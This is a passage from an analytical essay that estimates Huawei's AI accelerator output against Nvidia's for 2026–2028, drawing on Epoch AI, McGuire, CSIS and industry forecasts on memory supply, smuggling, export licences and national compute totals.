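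Huawei's supply of domestic memory wafers should grow about 3.4-fold in 2027. If yields also improve by 40%, halfway to the doubling by 2028, Huawei would have around 110 million GB of memory. That would be enough for about 1.2 million 950DTs with 96 GB each, equivalent to 0.6 million H100e, or about 390,000 of the new 960DTs, equivalent to 0.4 million. Huawei's output would then be 0.8% to 1.2% of Nvidia's, in line with Epoch AI's "around 1%".

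Another 750,000 950PRs would bring Huawei's total to between 0.8 and 1.0 million H100e, or 1.5% to 1.9% of Nvidia's. Huawei's output would be about the same as in 2026, while Nvidia's would double. Huawei's output would stay flat mainly because the stockpile of foreign memory, which supplies more than a third of its computing power in 2026, would run out.

The estimate is most sensitive to the number of 950PRs, because the HBM figures don't limit how many Huawei can make. If it made 1.5 million of them in 2027, its share would rise to between 2.3% and 2.7%. Smuggling on the scale that Epoch AI assumes for 2026 would add less than 0.1 percentage point.

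### The gap in memory bandwidth

Huawei compares better with Nvidia when output is measured in memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI projects that its 2026 output will have the bandwidth of 0.3 million H100s, or 1.4% of Nvidia's total. For 2028, it projects 2.8 million, or 3.2%. Nvidia's lead in bandwidth therefore shrinks from 71-fold to 32-fold, while its lead in arithmetic halves, a smaller improvement for Huawei.

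In 2026 nearly all of that gap comes from the amount of memory. Huawei's chips provide slightly more bandwidth per gigabyte than Nvidia's mix for the year, because the smaller 950DT uses shorter memory stacks with two-thirds of the capacity but still moves the full 4 TB/s. By 2028 Nvidia should have 2.9 times as much bandwidth per gigabyte as Huawei, because Rubin and Rubin Ultra use much faster memory.

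According to Epoch AI, the gap is smaller because bandwidth has historically improved more slowly than arithmetic, so a lead of three or four years gives Nvidia less of an advantage in bandwidth. The smaller gap helps Huawei with decode and similar work, but not with prefill.

Including Huawei's other chips raises its share of 2026 bandwidth to about 5.6%, compared with 3.8% of arithmetic. The 910C contributes the most bandwidth, but it uses stockpiled memory that Huawei can't replace. The 950PR makes up half of the chips but less than a third of the bandwidth. If Huawei responds to the HBM shortage by making more 950PRs, its H100e total will therefore overstate its capacity to serve long answers.

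Under the same assumptions about Chinese HBM, Huawei's share of bandwidth in 2027 would be roughly 2% to 3%. The choice between the 950DT and the 960DT affects this share less than it affects the share of arithmetic, because the 960DT has only a fifth less bandwidth per gigabyte than the 950DT.

### Why the two projections agree

The match at about 4% for 2026 is partly an accident. Converting McGuire's TPP totals to H100e makes the inputs easier to compare:

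| 2026 | McGuire, median | McGuire, high | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chips, millions | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| H100e per Huawei chip | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Huawei total, millions of H100e | 0.63 | 1.26 | 0.88 |
| Nvidia chips, millions | 6.75 | 6.75 | 5.9 |
| H100e per Nvidia chip | 4.7 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Nvidia total, millions of H100e | 31.8 | 31.8 | 23 |
| Huawei's share | 2.0% | 4.0% | 3.8% |

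Both totals in McGuire's high case are about 40% above Epoch AI's, so the two projections give nearly the same shares. McGuire projects more chips from both companies. The units also differ, because TPP counts the B300's extra FP4 speed while Epoch AI's formula rates the chip at FP8.

If McGuire had used FP8, Nvidia's total would have been about 24 million H100e, very close to Epoch AI's. Huawei's share would have been 2.7% in the median case and 5.3% in the high case. The two projections differ on how many chips Huawei makes. Epoch AI's count is halfway between McGuire's one million and two million, and its 3.8% share is also about halfway between the two recalculated shares.

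The two projections agree on performance per chip only because both take it from the companies' announcements. The number of Huawei chips has little effect on the overall gap. McGuire's two cases for that number differ by a factor of two, which moves Huawei's share from 2% to 4%, and Nvidia's total is still at least 25 times as large.

The two sets of inputs differ much more for 2027. McGuire's Nvidia total is equivalent to about 100 million H100s, a level Epoch AI expects Nvidia to approach only in 2028. McGuire assumes 10.1 million Nvidia chips with no memory limit, while Epoch AI assumes Nvidia has to share a scarce HBM supply with other companies. McGuire's two cases for Huawei, one million and two million H100e, are also at or above what Epoch AI's memory figures seem to allow. A shortage that affects both companies can lower both totals without changing the ratio between them much.

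### What the new 2027 chips change

Both projections use Huawei's 2025 roadmap, but Huawei has since moved the 960DT up to the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR to the third quarter. This change raises Huawei's projected output in McGuire's model but could lower it in Epoch AI's.

McGuire fixes the number of chips, so a better chip always means more output. If the 960DT follows the rule McGuire uses for Nvidia and makes up 20% of Huawei's chips in its first year, the high case would contain 3.2 million 950s and 800,000 960DTs, with a combined TPP of 38 billion instead of 32 billion. Nvidia's total also needs revising because most of Rubin Ultra has probably slipped to 2028. If all 10.1 million Nvidia chips are Rubins at their current rating, Nvidia's total is 1,418 billion, and Huawei's becomes 2.7% of that.

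The 960PR would add a little more. Its FP4 rating gives it a TPP of 32,000, four times the 950's. If 200,000 of Huawei's chips were 960PRs, which is probably too many for a chip launched in the third quarter, the share in the high case would reach 3.0%. Under the most extreme assumption, that all four million chips are 960DTs, it would reach 4.5%.

Epoch AI's method starts from memory supply, so a faster switch to the 960DT would lower its projection of Huawei's total computing power. At its full 288 GB, the chip provides a third less computing power per gigabyte than the smaller 950DT. With 192 GB, it would provide the same amount per gigabyte. Huawei could also use foreign memory, but the number of chips would then depend on how much memory smugglers can deliver.

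| Huawei's share of Nvidia's output in 2027 | Share |
|---|---|
| McGuire, median case, as published | 1% |
| McGuire, high case, as published | 2% |
| Median case with the 960DT and no Rubin Ultra | 1.4% |
| High case with the 960DT and no Rubin Ultra | 2.7% |
| Epoch AI's inputs, Chinese HBM only | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| The same, plus 750,000 950PRs | 1.5% to 1.9% |

The memory-based estimates are more believable for 2027. McGuire wrote before most of the evidence on Huawei's 2026 supply was available and had to guess how fast production would grow. The best estimate seems to be 1.5% to 2%, with 3% possible if Huawei makes many more PR chips or finds more HBM.

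### More favourable views of Huawei

Huawei claims that better systems can supply enough computing power, but it doesn't say that it will match Nvidia's total output. Value The Markets' *How Huawei plans to outperform global tech leaders with less powerful chips* quotes Eric Xu as saying that Huawei's large systems would "sustainably meet long-term demand for computing power". In Reuters' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*, Wang Shen of the research firm Omdia similarly says that Huawei is using its strength in networking and China's plentiful power supply to make up for weaker chip manufacturing.

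Networking can raise the share of rated performance that customers get, but it doesn't increase the number of chips. The Atlas 950 SuperCluster in Huawei's 2025 plans would contain more than 520,000 950DTs. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 320,000 in 2026, so the whole year's production would fill less than two-thirds of one SuperCluster.

Whether Huawei can supply enough also depends on how quickly demand grows. McGuire notes that the computing power needed for a leading training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018, or almost 18-fold over two years. Huawei's output grows only 3.3-fold between 2025 and 2027, even in the high case. This comparison is a bit unfair to Huawei, since the largest training runs are only one part of demand, but Huawei has said it can't keep up with orders.

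Huawei's faster release schedule has also impressed people. AP's *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026) presented the September announcements as a sign that the AI gap between China and the US is narrowing. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told the agency that Huawei had upgraded its large systems in a year, far quicker than before. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes Huawei's ambition to replace Nvidia in China and compete worldwide. These are good reasons to take Huawei's engineering seriously, but they concern launch dates, and a company can release new chips faster while still making very few of them.

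Nvidia has made some of the strongest statements about Huawei as a rival. In the autumn of 2025, Huang said that China was "nanoseconds behind" the US in chipmaking. McGuire told ChinaTalk that this was patently false and blamed the incentives in US policy. He argued that if the government allows exports only of chips slightly better than China's best, American companies gain from exaggerating how good Chinese chips are. Huang gave no output figures, so his remark is hard to test against the projections.

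Huang's more recent comments, that Nvidia has lost nearly all of its Chinese market, fit the evidence better. Park's *The Great Decoupling* reports that the brokerage Bernstein expects Nvidia's share of that market to fall from 39% in 2024 to 8% in 2026, with Huawei at about 50%. TechRepublic's *Huawei Touts ’62 Times Quicker’ AI Chips to Overwhelm Nvidia* reports that a Bernstein analyst, Qingyuan Lin, had earlier called Huawei's roadmap a strong signal of confidence in China's supply chain, but said it also showed how far Huawei lagged. Huawei can easily lead the Chinese market after Nvidia's losses there and still produce only a small fraction of Nvidia's worldwide output.

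Morgan Stanley's forecast is also about revenue in China. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* reports that the bank expects Chinese suppliers to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026. By 2030 it expects a market of $67 billion, 86% of it supplied domestically. Chinese suppliers' sales would therefore grow about 29% a year, reaching roughly $27 billion in 2027. Revenue is a loose guide to computing power because chips get cheaper for the same performance. Still, the bank forecasts steady growth, while Nvidia's computing output may double in 2027.

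### Other forecasts of Huawei's production

Forecasts that count chips are easier to compare with the two projections. The research firm DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.123 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136%, with Huawei taking more than half of the domestic market. If Huawei's share of shipments is similar, it will ship roughly 1.1 million chips or more. DIGITIMES puts Chinese companies' share of the global market at only about 13%, which it attributes to low yields, unreliable HBM supply and the dominance of Nvidia's software.

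Gao reported in *Huawei doubles AI chip output* (2025) that Huawei's own plan from autumn 2025 was lower, at about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies in total. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* adds that these numbers included dies already in stock and relied on internal estimates of yield. Bloomberg Economics, quoted in the newspaper, saw the plan as real progress in getting around the export controls but also as evidence of their limits. Park calls the 1.6 million dies a theoretical ceiling because of the HBM shortage.

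JP Morgan forecast that Chinese factories would produce 800,000 to 850,000 Ascend dies in 2026, according to 3DTested. The bank also expected Cambricon, a smaller Chinese chip designer, to get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC in 2026 and 450,000 to 480,000 in 2027. That is an increase of about 40%, far less than the doubling McGuire assumes for Huawei in the same year.

Setting each of these against the same Nvidia total of 23 million H100e shows how much they matter:

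| Forecast for 2026 | Huawei chips | H100e | Share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| JP Morgan, Chinese-made dies only | about 410,000 | 0.31 million | 1.4% |
| Huawei's 2025 plan | 800,000 | 0.56 million | 2.4% |
| McGuire, median case | 1 million | 0.63 million | 2.7% |
| DIGITIMES | at least 1.1 million | at least 0.63 million | at least 2.7% |
| Epoch AI | 1.5 million | 0.88 million | 3.8% |
| McGuire, high case | 2 million | 1.26 million | 5.5% |

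The first two rows assume two dies per chip, and the second also assumes that Huawei uses any dies left over from the 910C to make 950s. DIGITIMES doesn't split Huawei's shipments by chip, so the table uses Epoch AI's average of 0.59 H100e per chip. Epoch AI's estimate is near the top of the range, so if it is wrong, the gap is more likely to be wider than narrower.

### If Chinese memory ramps faster

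The best argument for a much higher Huawei total is that memory may stop limiting production sooner than expected. Patel and colleagues write that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all of its advanced capacity for them, and that their yield assumptions are conservative. On this view, Huawei could make many more chips if it had more HBM. Forecasters have already brought CXMT's timeline forward once, by about two years. According to SemiAnalysis, CXMT was also preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market, and the listing should help it pay for more factories.

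If CXMT reached its 2028 output a year early, Huawei could make just under a million H100e with Chinese HBM in 2027, and 750,000 950PRs would bring the total to about 1.3 million H100e. That would be 2.7% of Nvidia's output instead of 1.5% to 1.9%, a large gain for Chinese customers but little change in the comparison with Nvidia.

Removing the memory limit makes a much bigger difference. With 80,000 wafers a month and the yields from Epoch AI's phone-chip example, SMIC could make about 48 million good 950 dies in 2027. If a fifth of packages failed, Huawei would have around 19 million chips, worth 9.7 million H100e, or about a fifth of Nvidia's output. But SMIC would have to stop making everything else on those lines, including advanced phone chips, and China would need many times more HBM than anyone forecasts for that year.

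Epoch AI considers a similar scenario for 2028 in which Huawei smuggles in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supply. Huawei's output would rise to about 11 million H100e, or 11% of Nvidia's. The smuggled HBM would be nearly as much as Nvidia would use. It would cost over $40 billion at $15 per GB, a price that Epoch AI calls very conservative, and about $450 billion at the $4,000 a stack that a Shenzhen broker quoted this year.

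In Epoch AI's most optimistic case for Chinese factories, China has memory capacity of two million wafers a month in 2030 and uses 30% of it for HBM. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100e, or 12% to 18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. That estimate assumes an FP4 rating of 16 PFLOPS for the Ascend 980, but Huawei has since announced 28. Measured by TPP, the new rating would raise the range to 21 to 32 million. Measured at FP8, the range would fall slightly, because Huawei's new target is 7.2 PFLOPS, 10% less than the 8 that Epoch AI's assumption implies.

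## From two companies to national totals

Comparing Huawei's output with Nvidia's leaves out Google, Amazon and AMD, several smaller Chinese designers, and the foreign chips that Chinese companies use. Adding the other designers changes little. In 2026, Chinese designers will supply about 3% to 4% as much computing power as Western ones, which is roughly the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's. Including foreign chips makes a much bigger difference. About 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the US, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

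### The other designers

Google's accelerators are called TPUs, Amazon's are called Trainium, and AMD sells the Instinct series. TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan, as it does Nvidia's, so "Western" here describes the companies that design them. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives a breakdown for the last quarter of 2025:

| Designer | H100e, Q4 2025 | Share |
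|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

Huawei's output that quarter was 4.5% of Nvidia's and 3.0% of the four Western companies' combined. Google's TPU output has grown quickly since then. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom, which handles TPU production for Google, shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, or 2 million H100e. That is more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole year.

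In China, the best figures outside Huawei are for Cambricon. Epoch AI estimates that it sold about 110,000 Siyuan 590 accelerators in 2025, each worth 0.26 of an H100. That comes to 29,000 H100e, compared with 530,000 for Huawei. Cambricon's target for 2026 is 500,000 chips, or about 130,000 H100e if they average the same rating. The average could differ because about 200,000 of the chips would be less advanced models, while the new Siyuan 690 should be better.

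Alibaba, Baidu and others also design accelerators, but Epoch AI's dataset doesn't cover them. DIGITIMES forecasts 2.12 million high-end Chinese chips in 2026, more than half of them Huawei's, which leaves at most 1.06 million for other companies. If each of those chips had Cambricon's rating, together they would equal about 0.28 million H100e. Huawei would then supply 76% to 87% of China's domestic output.

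Epoch AI thinks the chip designers it leaves out account for less than 10% of the world's stock of AI compute. That omission could still be large relative to China's stock. The designers Epoch AI covers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, and 10% of that is 2 million, about as much as China's entire stock.

A rough total for 2026, in H100e, looks like this:

Western designers: 23 million (Nvidia) + 6 million (Google) + 2 million (AMD and Amazon) = 31 million

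Chinese designers: 0.88 million (Huawei) + 0.13 to 0.28 million (others) = 1.0 to 1.2 million

The Google figure is based on 1 million H100e in each of the first two quarters and 2 million in each of the last two. The AMD and Amazon figures are based on their late-2025 rates, which are probably too low. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's 23 million may be too high, because it includes many Rubins and Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July. By these figures, Western designers supply 27 to 31 times as much compute as Chinese ones, while Nvidia supplies 26 times as much as Huawei.

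### How Epoch AI counts chips

These totals come mostly from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open dataset that estimates how many accelerators each designer has delivered. Few companies publish that number, so Epoch AI uses whatever evidence each one provides.

For Nvidia, the model starts with the computing revenue the company reports every quarter. It splits this revenue between chip generations using comments from earnings calls, then divides each generation's revenue by an estimated price per chip. The results are fairly close to what the company has disclosed. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, said it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The model's estimates are 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

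Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, so Epoch AI works from Broadcom's revenue:

$20 billion of AI chip revenue in 2025 × 65% for custom accelerators × about 90% for Google ≈ $12 billion

It then estimates what each TPU costs to make and adds Broadcom's margin. A chip that costs $4,800 to make sells for $12,000 at a 60% margin. The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the mix of generations. The same $12 billion would buy a million of the newest TPUs at $12,000 each, or almost three million of the previous generation at $4,100 each.

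Amazon said in February 2026 that it had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 2.5 million from satellite images of data centres and other evidence. For Cambricon, Epoch AI starts with the 117,436 units in the company's annual report and subtracts about 7,200 small chips for devices outside data centres.

Huawei publishes nothing comparable, so Epoch AI combines other analysts' estimates. These estimates are the weakest part of the dataset for comparing the two countries. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Huawei in 2025 is 450,000 to 620,000 H100e, but its sources differ by more than that. Bernstein's estimate of 350,000 910Bs and 350,000 910Cs converts to only about 400,000 H100e. The US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 chips converts to at most 160,000 H100e, though Epoch AI thinks that figure may cover only chips made entirely in China.

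The quarterly figures for Huawei are even rougher. The 132,000 H100e in Voronoi's table is a quarter of Epoch AI's annual estimate, so it probably doesn't show whether production rose during the year.

Epoch AI converts the chip counts to H100e and runs thousands of simulations with different inputs to get a range. In most of its 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. The dataset counts chips that customers have received, even if they are not yet running, and doesn't subtract those that have broken down or been retired. Old chips make up only a small part of the total because sales are growing so fast.

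### Growth of 2.5, 2.6 or 4.6 times a year

Two Epoch AI findings from autumn 2026 seem to describe very different rates of growth. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Jason Li finds much faster growth in the world's capacity for agentic inference, which means running models that carry out long, multi-step tasks.

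The two rates differ in two ways. The first is for new chips (a flow) and the second for all chips sold so far (a stock). The first also counts 8-bit operations, while the second uses Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which takes account of memory and the links between chips too. Li's comparison includes a third rate that separates the two effects:

| What is counted | Measure | Growth in a year |
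|---|---|---|
| New chips | 8-bit operations | 2.5-fold |
| All chips to date | 8-bit operations | 2.6-fold |
| All chips to date | Agentic inference | 4.6-fold |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the measure. Switching from flow to stock has little effect because a stock eventually grows at the same rate as the additions to it if that rate is steady, but it lags when the rate changes. New capacity grew about sixfold in 2023, and Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimated that total capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

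Each country's share depends heavily on whether it is measured by stock or flow. Chinese designers supply 3% to 4% of new computing power, but China has about 10% of the stock because it imported many chips before the controls tightened.

The choice of measure probably also affects China's share. Newer chips account for most of the extra growth in inference capacity, and China has few of the newest ones. If inference capacity per 8-bit operation rose 1.8-fold everywhere else, as Li's figures imply for the world, and not at all in China, China's 10% share of operations would be only about 6% of inference capacity. This is an extreme case because Huawei's large systems have strong links between chips, and its newer chips have more bandwidth per operation than Nvidia's.

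### The H200s that mostly didn't arrive

Legal imports could have increased China's computing power faster than Huawei's production could. When the Trump administration announced that it would allow H200 sales, McGuire modelled exports of 3 million chips in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027. The 2026 exports alone would have given China more computing power than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029, even with high estimates of Huawei's production.

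Later figures support that claim. An H200 has the same arithmetic rating as an H100, so 3 million of them equal 3 million H100e, or 3.4 times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output for 2026. An equal split among Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance would have given each company 750,000. McGuire calculated that a data centre with that many H200s would be about three times as powerful as xAI's Colossus, then the world's largest.

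Nvidia delivered very few H200 chips to China for most of the year. By July the Commerce Department had approved around ten Chinese buyers, but US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that shipments were "trivial", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). In August ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips, according to a Reuters story that the Deccan Chronicle ran as *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026).

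The licences allowed far more. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts the limit at 100,000 chips per company, which would be about a million across ten buyers. But most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that this meant keeping the chips in Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

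Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper products to China then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said the company was "no longer shipping" these products, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by Ya Libnan. Kress gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia's next quarterly forecast includes no data-centre revenue from China.

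At the $22,000 to $30,000 that Epoch AI estimates for a Hopper chip in 2025, $2.4 billion in revenue would equal 80,000 to 110,000 H200s. The number is lower if the revenue includes whole servers, and some of the chips may be in Hong Kong. China therefore got around 3% of what McGuire's scenario assumed for the year. Nvidia had made many more H200s for China than it delivered. IFP, an American think tank, counted 250,000 built by early 2026 and argued that they used manufacturing capacity that would otherwise have served American customers.

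### Smuggled chips

Smuggling has probably brought more computing power into China than recent legal sales have. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100e into the country by the end of 2025, about a third of its total, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median estimate for 2025 alone is 480,000.

Epoch AI estimates total smuggling into China in two ways. The first starts with the chips that smugglers diverted on the way to legitimate customers, according to indictments and news reports. These add up to about 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI then adjusts for false allegations, chips that never reached China, and undetected cases. Its median guess is that investigators and journalists find a quarter of all smuggling, with a range of 10% to 80%. This method gives an estimate of 530,000 H100e.

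The second method starts from the market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of dealers, 38 to 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each might sell in a year, about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which brings the total to 700,000 H100e. Because both methods are meant to count the same chips, Epoch AI averages the results, with more weight on the first.

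Two cases make up almost 90% of the alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips, or about 141,000 H100e. The other involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them in Megaspeed's data centres. If the missing chips are outside China, the first estimate would fall considerably.

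Trade records give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the Supermicro case's ratio of chips to dollars, the $3.2 billion difference would be about 180,000 H100e through Malaysia alone, over a quarter of the 660,000.

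Smuggled chips also affect which company supplies most of China's computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reported in spring 2026 that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source, measured by rated performance. That is probably right for legal supply. But Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 was about 0.7 million H100e, barely more than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips, almost all of which are Nvidia's. Adding the H20s and other chips Nvidia sold legally would still have put Nvidia ahead at the end of 2025.

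### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in other countries. US rules generally allowed this until November 2026. McGuire found no evidence of a large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran itself, so Chinese companies using computing power abroad have mostly rented it.

A rented chip is easy to count more than once. If an American company rents its data centre in Malaysia to a Chinese laboratory, a careless total could include the same chips under Malaysia by location, the United States by ownership and China by use. Epoch AI estimates location, ownership and use separately. Its import data shows where chips end up, its *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns them, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a count of who uses them.

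Totals by ownership and by location can be similar even though they measure different things. Five American cloud companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, and 72% of the world's AI compute is in the US, but some of what those companies own is abroad. A comparison by use should add the chips that Chinese users rent from foreign owners to China's total and subtract them from the total of the owner's country. An Ascend chip that Alibaba buys and rents to a start-up inside China should count only once.

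The US has tightened its rules on renting. Since 19 November 2026, it has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The change came too late to affect much of 2026 but could matter a lot in 2027. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

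### What China gained in 2026

With these pieces, it is possible to draw up a rough account of the computing power that China added in 2026:

| Source | Central estimate, million H100e | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 0.88 | 0.56–1.26 | Epoch AI; range from Huawei's 2025 plan to McGuire's high case |
| Other Chinese designers | 0.13 | 0.08–0.28 | Cambricon's target; range from JP Morgan and DIGITIMES |
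| Legal H200 imports | 0.10 | 0.08–0.11 | Nvidia's revenue divided by price |
| Smuggled chips | 0.48 | 0.19–1.29 | Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 |
| Total inside China | 1.6 | 0.9–2.9 | |
| Rented abroad | unknown | – | 0.23 for every 100,000 B300s |

The true total is unlikely to be near either end of the range, since that would require every estimate to be wrong in the same direction. The smuggling estimate is the least certain in the table because it is for the previous year. Prosecutors have since disrupted several large operations, and a few companies could buy H200s legally, so smuggling may have fallen. But demand in China has risen, and smugglers may have switched to newer, more powerful chips.

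Rented computing power could be large enough to change the comparison between national totals, but both Epoch AI's smuggling report and the best-known count of each country's chips leave it out. Even 500,000 rented B300s, fewer than a tenth of the chips Nvidia makes in a year, would add about 1.1 million H100e, more than Huawei's total output.

If world sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year from their level in late 2025, they will total about 33 million H100e in 2026. China's 1.6 million would be about 5% of that. China had roughly 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025, so its stock would nearly double, while the world's would grow more than 2.6-fold. China's share of the world's stock would fall from almost 10% to about 7%, not counting rented chips.

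China's compute supply in 2027 depends more on policy than on Huawei. Huawei's output should stay near 1 million H100e, and legal imports will be zero unless Nvidia starts shipping again. The 4.5 million H200s in McGuire's 2027 scenario would supply over four times as much compute as Huawei.

### Why 14.3 million to 4.6 million looks so close

The best-known count of each country's chips makes China look much stronger than these figures do. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper by Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, projected that the US would have 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. (One heading in the paper gives 4.8 million, but its components add up to 4.6.)

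Of China's 4.6 million accelerators, 2.7 million are Nvidia chips modified for the Chinese market and 1.9 million are Huawei's. Both numbers now look too high. The paper assumed 1.9 million H20s and similar chips over 2024 and 2025, but the US blocked H20 sales in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that China received 220,000 H100e of these chips, or about 1.5 million H20s. Its estimates for Huawei add up to 1.25 million chips over the two years, rather than 1.9 million. With both corrections, China would have about 3.5 million accelerators, and the ratio would be about four to one.

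Converting chips to computing power widens the gap further. An H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, because Nvidia cut it down to meet the export rules. Without smuggled chips, which CSIS also leaves out, Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100e at the end of 2025, an average of a third of an H100 per chip. The US had about 14.4 million H100e, or 12 times as much, if it had 72% of the world's 20 million. Including smuggled chips brings the ratio back to about eight to one.

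The remaining difference from the 27- to 31-fold gap in yearly output arises because more than half of the computing power in China comes from foreign chips, which a comparison of output by Chinese companies leaves out. The Western figure also includes chips that go to countries other than the US.

Spending shows a similar gap to the stock of chips. McGuire reports that American cloud companies were investing seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors in 2025, and that Goldman Sachs expected them to invest nine times as much by 2027.

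### Does one large laboratory matter more?

CSIS argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one laboratory to train a model comparable to the best American ones, so national totals are the wrong comparison. When its paper came out, the largest American training cluster had about 100,000 chips. CSIS thought China could match that and perhaps keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. It expected this strategy to fail in the longer run because a single leading model might need millions of chips by 2030.

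The paper also describes China's plan to pool computing power in a national network, with a target of 300 exaflops by 2025. It compares this with 8,840 exaflops for five American companies, about 30 times as much. The American total counts each H100 at 4 petaflops, its sparse rating. The dense rating is half that, which lowers the ratio to about 15. Even that ratio is uncertain because the paper doesn't give the number format behind China's target.

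The basic argument is sound, because training a model takes one large cluster rather than a national average. Smuggled chips alone provided about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American laboratory, had at the end of 2025, and Huawei's entire output for 2026 would exceed that by a third. A government willing to take chips away from everyone else could therefore give one laboratory a great deal of computing power.

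However, chip counts make this look easier than it is. 100,000 H20s have the arithmetic performance of only 15,000 H100s. China's stock also mixes H20s, older Nvidia chips, smuggled Blackwells and Ascends, which are hard to combine in one training run. Its ownership is split among competing companies.

There is little sign of such concentration so far. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. American laboratories are also growing. If xAI's computing power grows at the same rate as the world's stock, it will reach about 1.7 million H100e by the end of 2026, nearly twice what Huawei makes that year.

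## How past estimates fared and which errors would matter

Forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips, and later estimates were at the top of that range. The lowest forecasts therefore look too low by a factor of two to four, though the real error is smaller because several covered only some of Huawei's chips. Even so, they all put Huawei's computing power at roughly 1% to 5% of Nvidia's.

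### Forecasts for 2025

The US Commerce Department gave the lowest estimate. In June 2025 the department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei's "production capacity" for Ascend chips that year would be "at or below 200,000", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) and *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*, which quotes him. If the figure covers only chips made entirely in China, as Epoch AI suggests, it could be correct and still be only a quarter of Huawei's total.

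McGuire also cites people familiar with Huawei's plans, who expected 300,000 to 400,000 chips. Bloomberg's story, as Gulf News printed it, gives a figure of about 300,000 for 2025, but that covers only the 910C. It also puts the whole Ascend line at up to 1 million dies. The 910Cs would use 600,000 of those, at two dies each, leaving enough for as many as 400,000 of the single-die 910B. That would bring the total to as many as 700,000 chips. McGuire told ChinaTalk that the 300,000 figure validated Commerce's 200,000, but the total with the 910Bs included undermines it.

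McGuire's other low figure, 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, comes from SemiAnalysis. It is closer to the firm's forecast for 2026 than to the 805,000 it published for 2025. Patel and colleagues called the reported 200,000 "significantly off the mark".

In May 2025, the Japanese brokerage Mizuho made one of the earliest and most accurate forecasts, expecting Huawei to ship 700,000 chips across the 910 series in 2025, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

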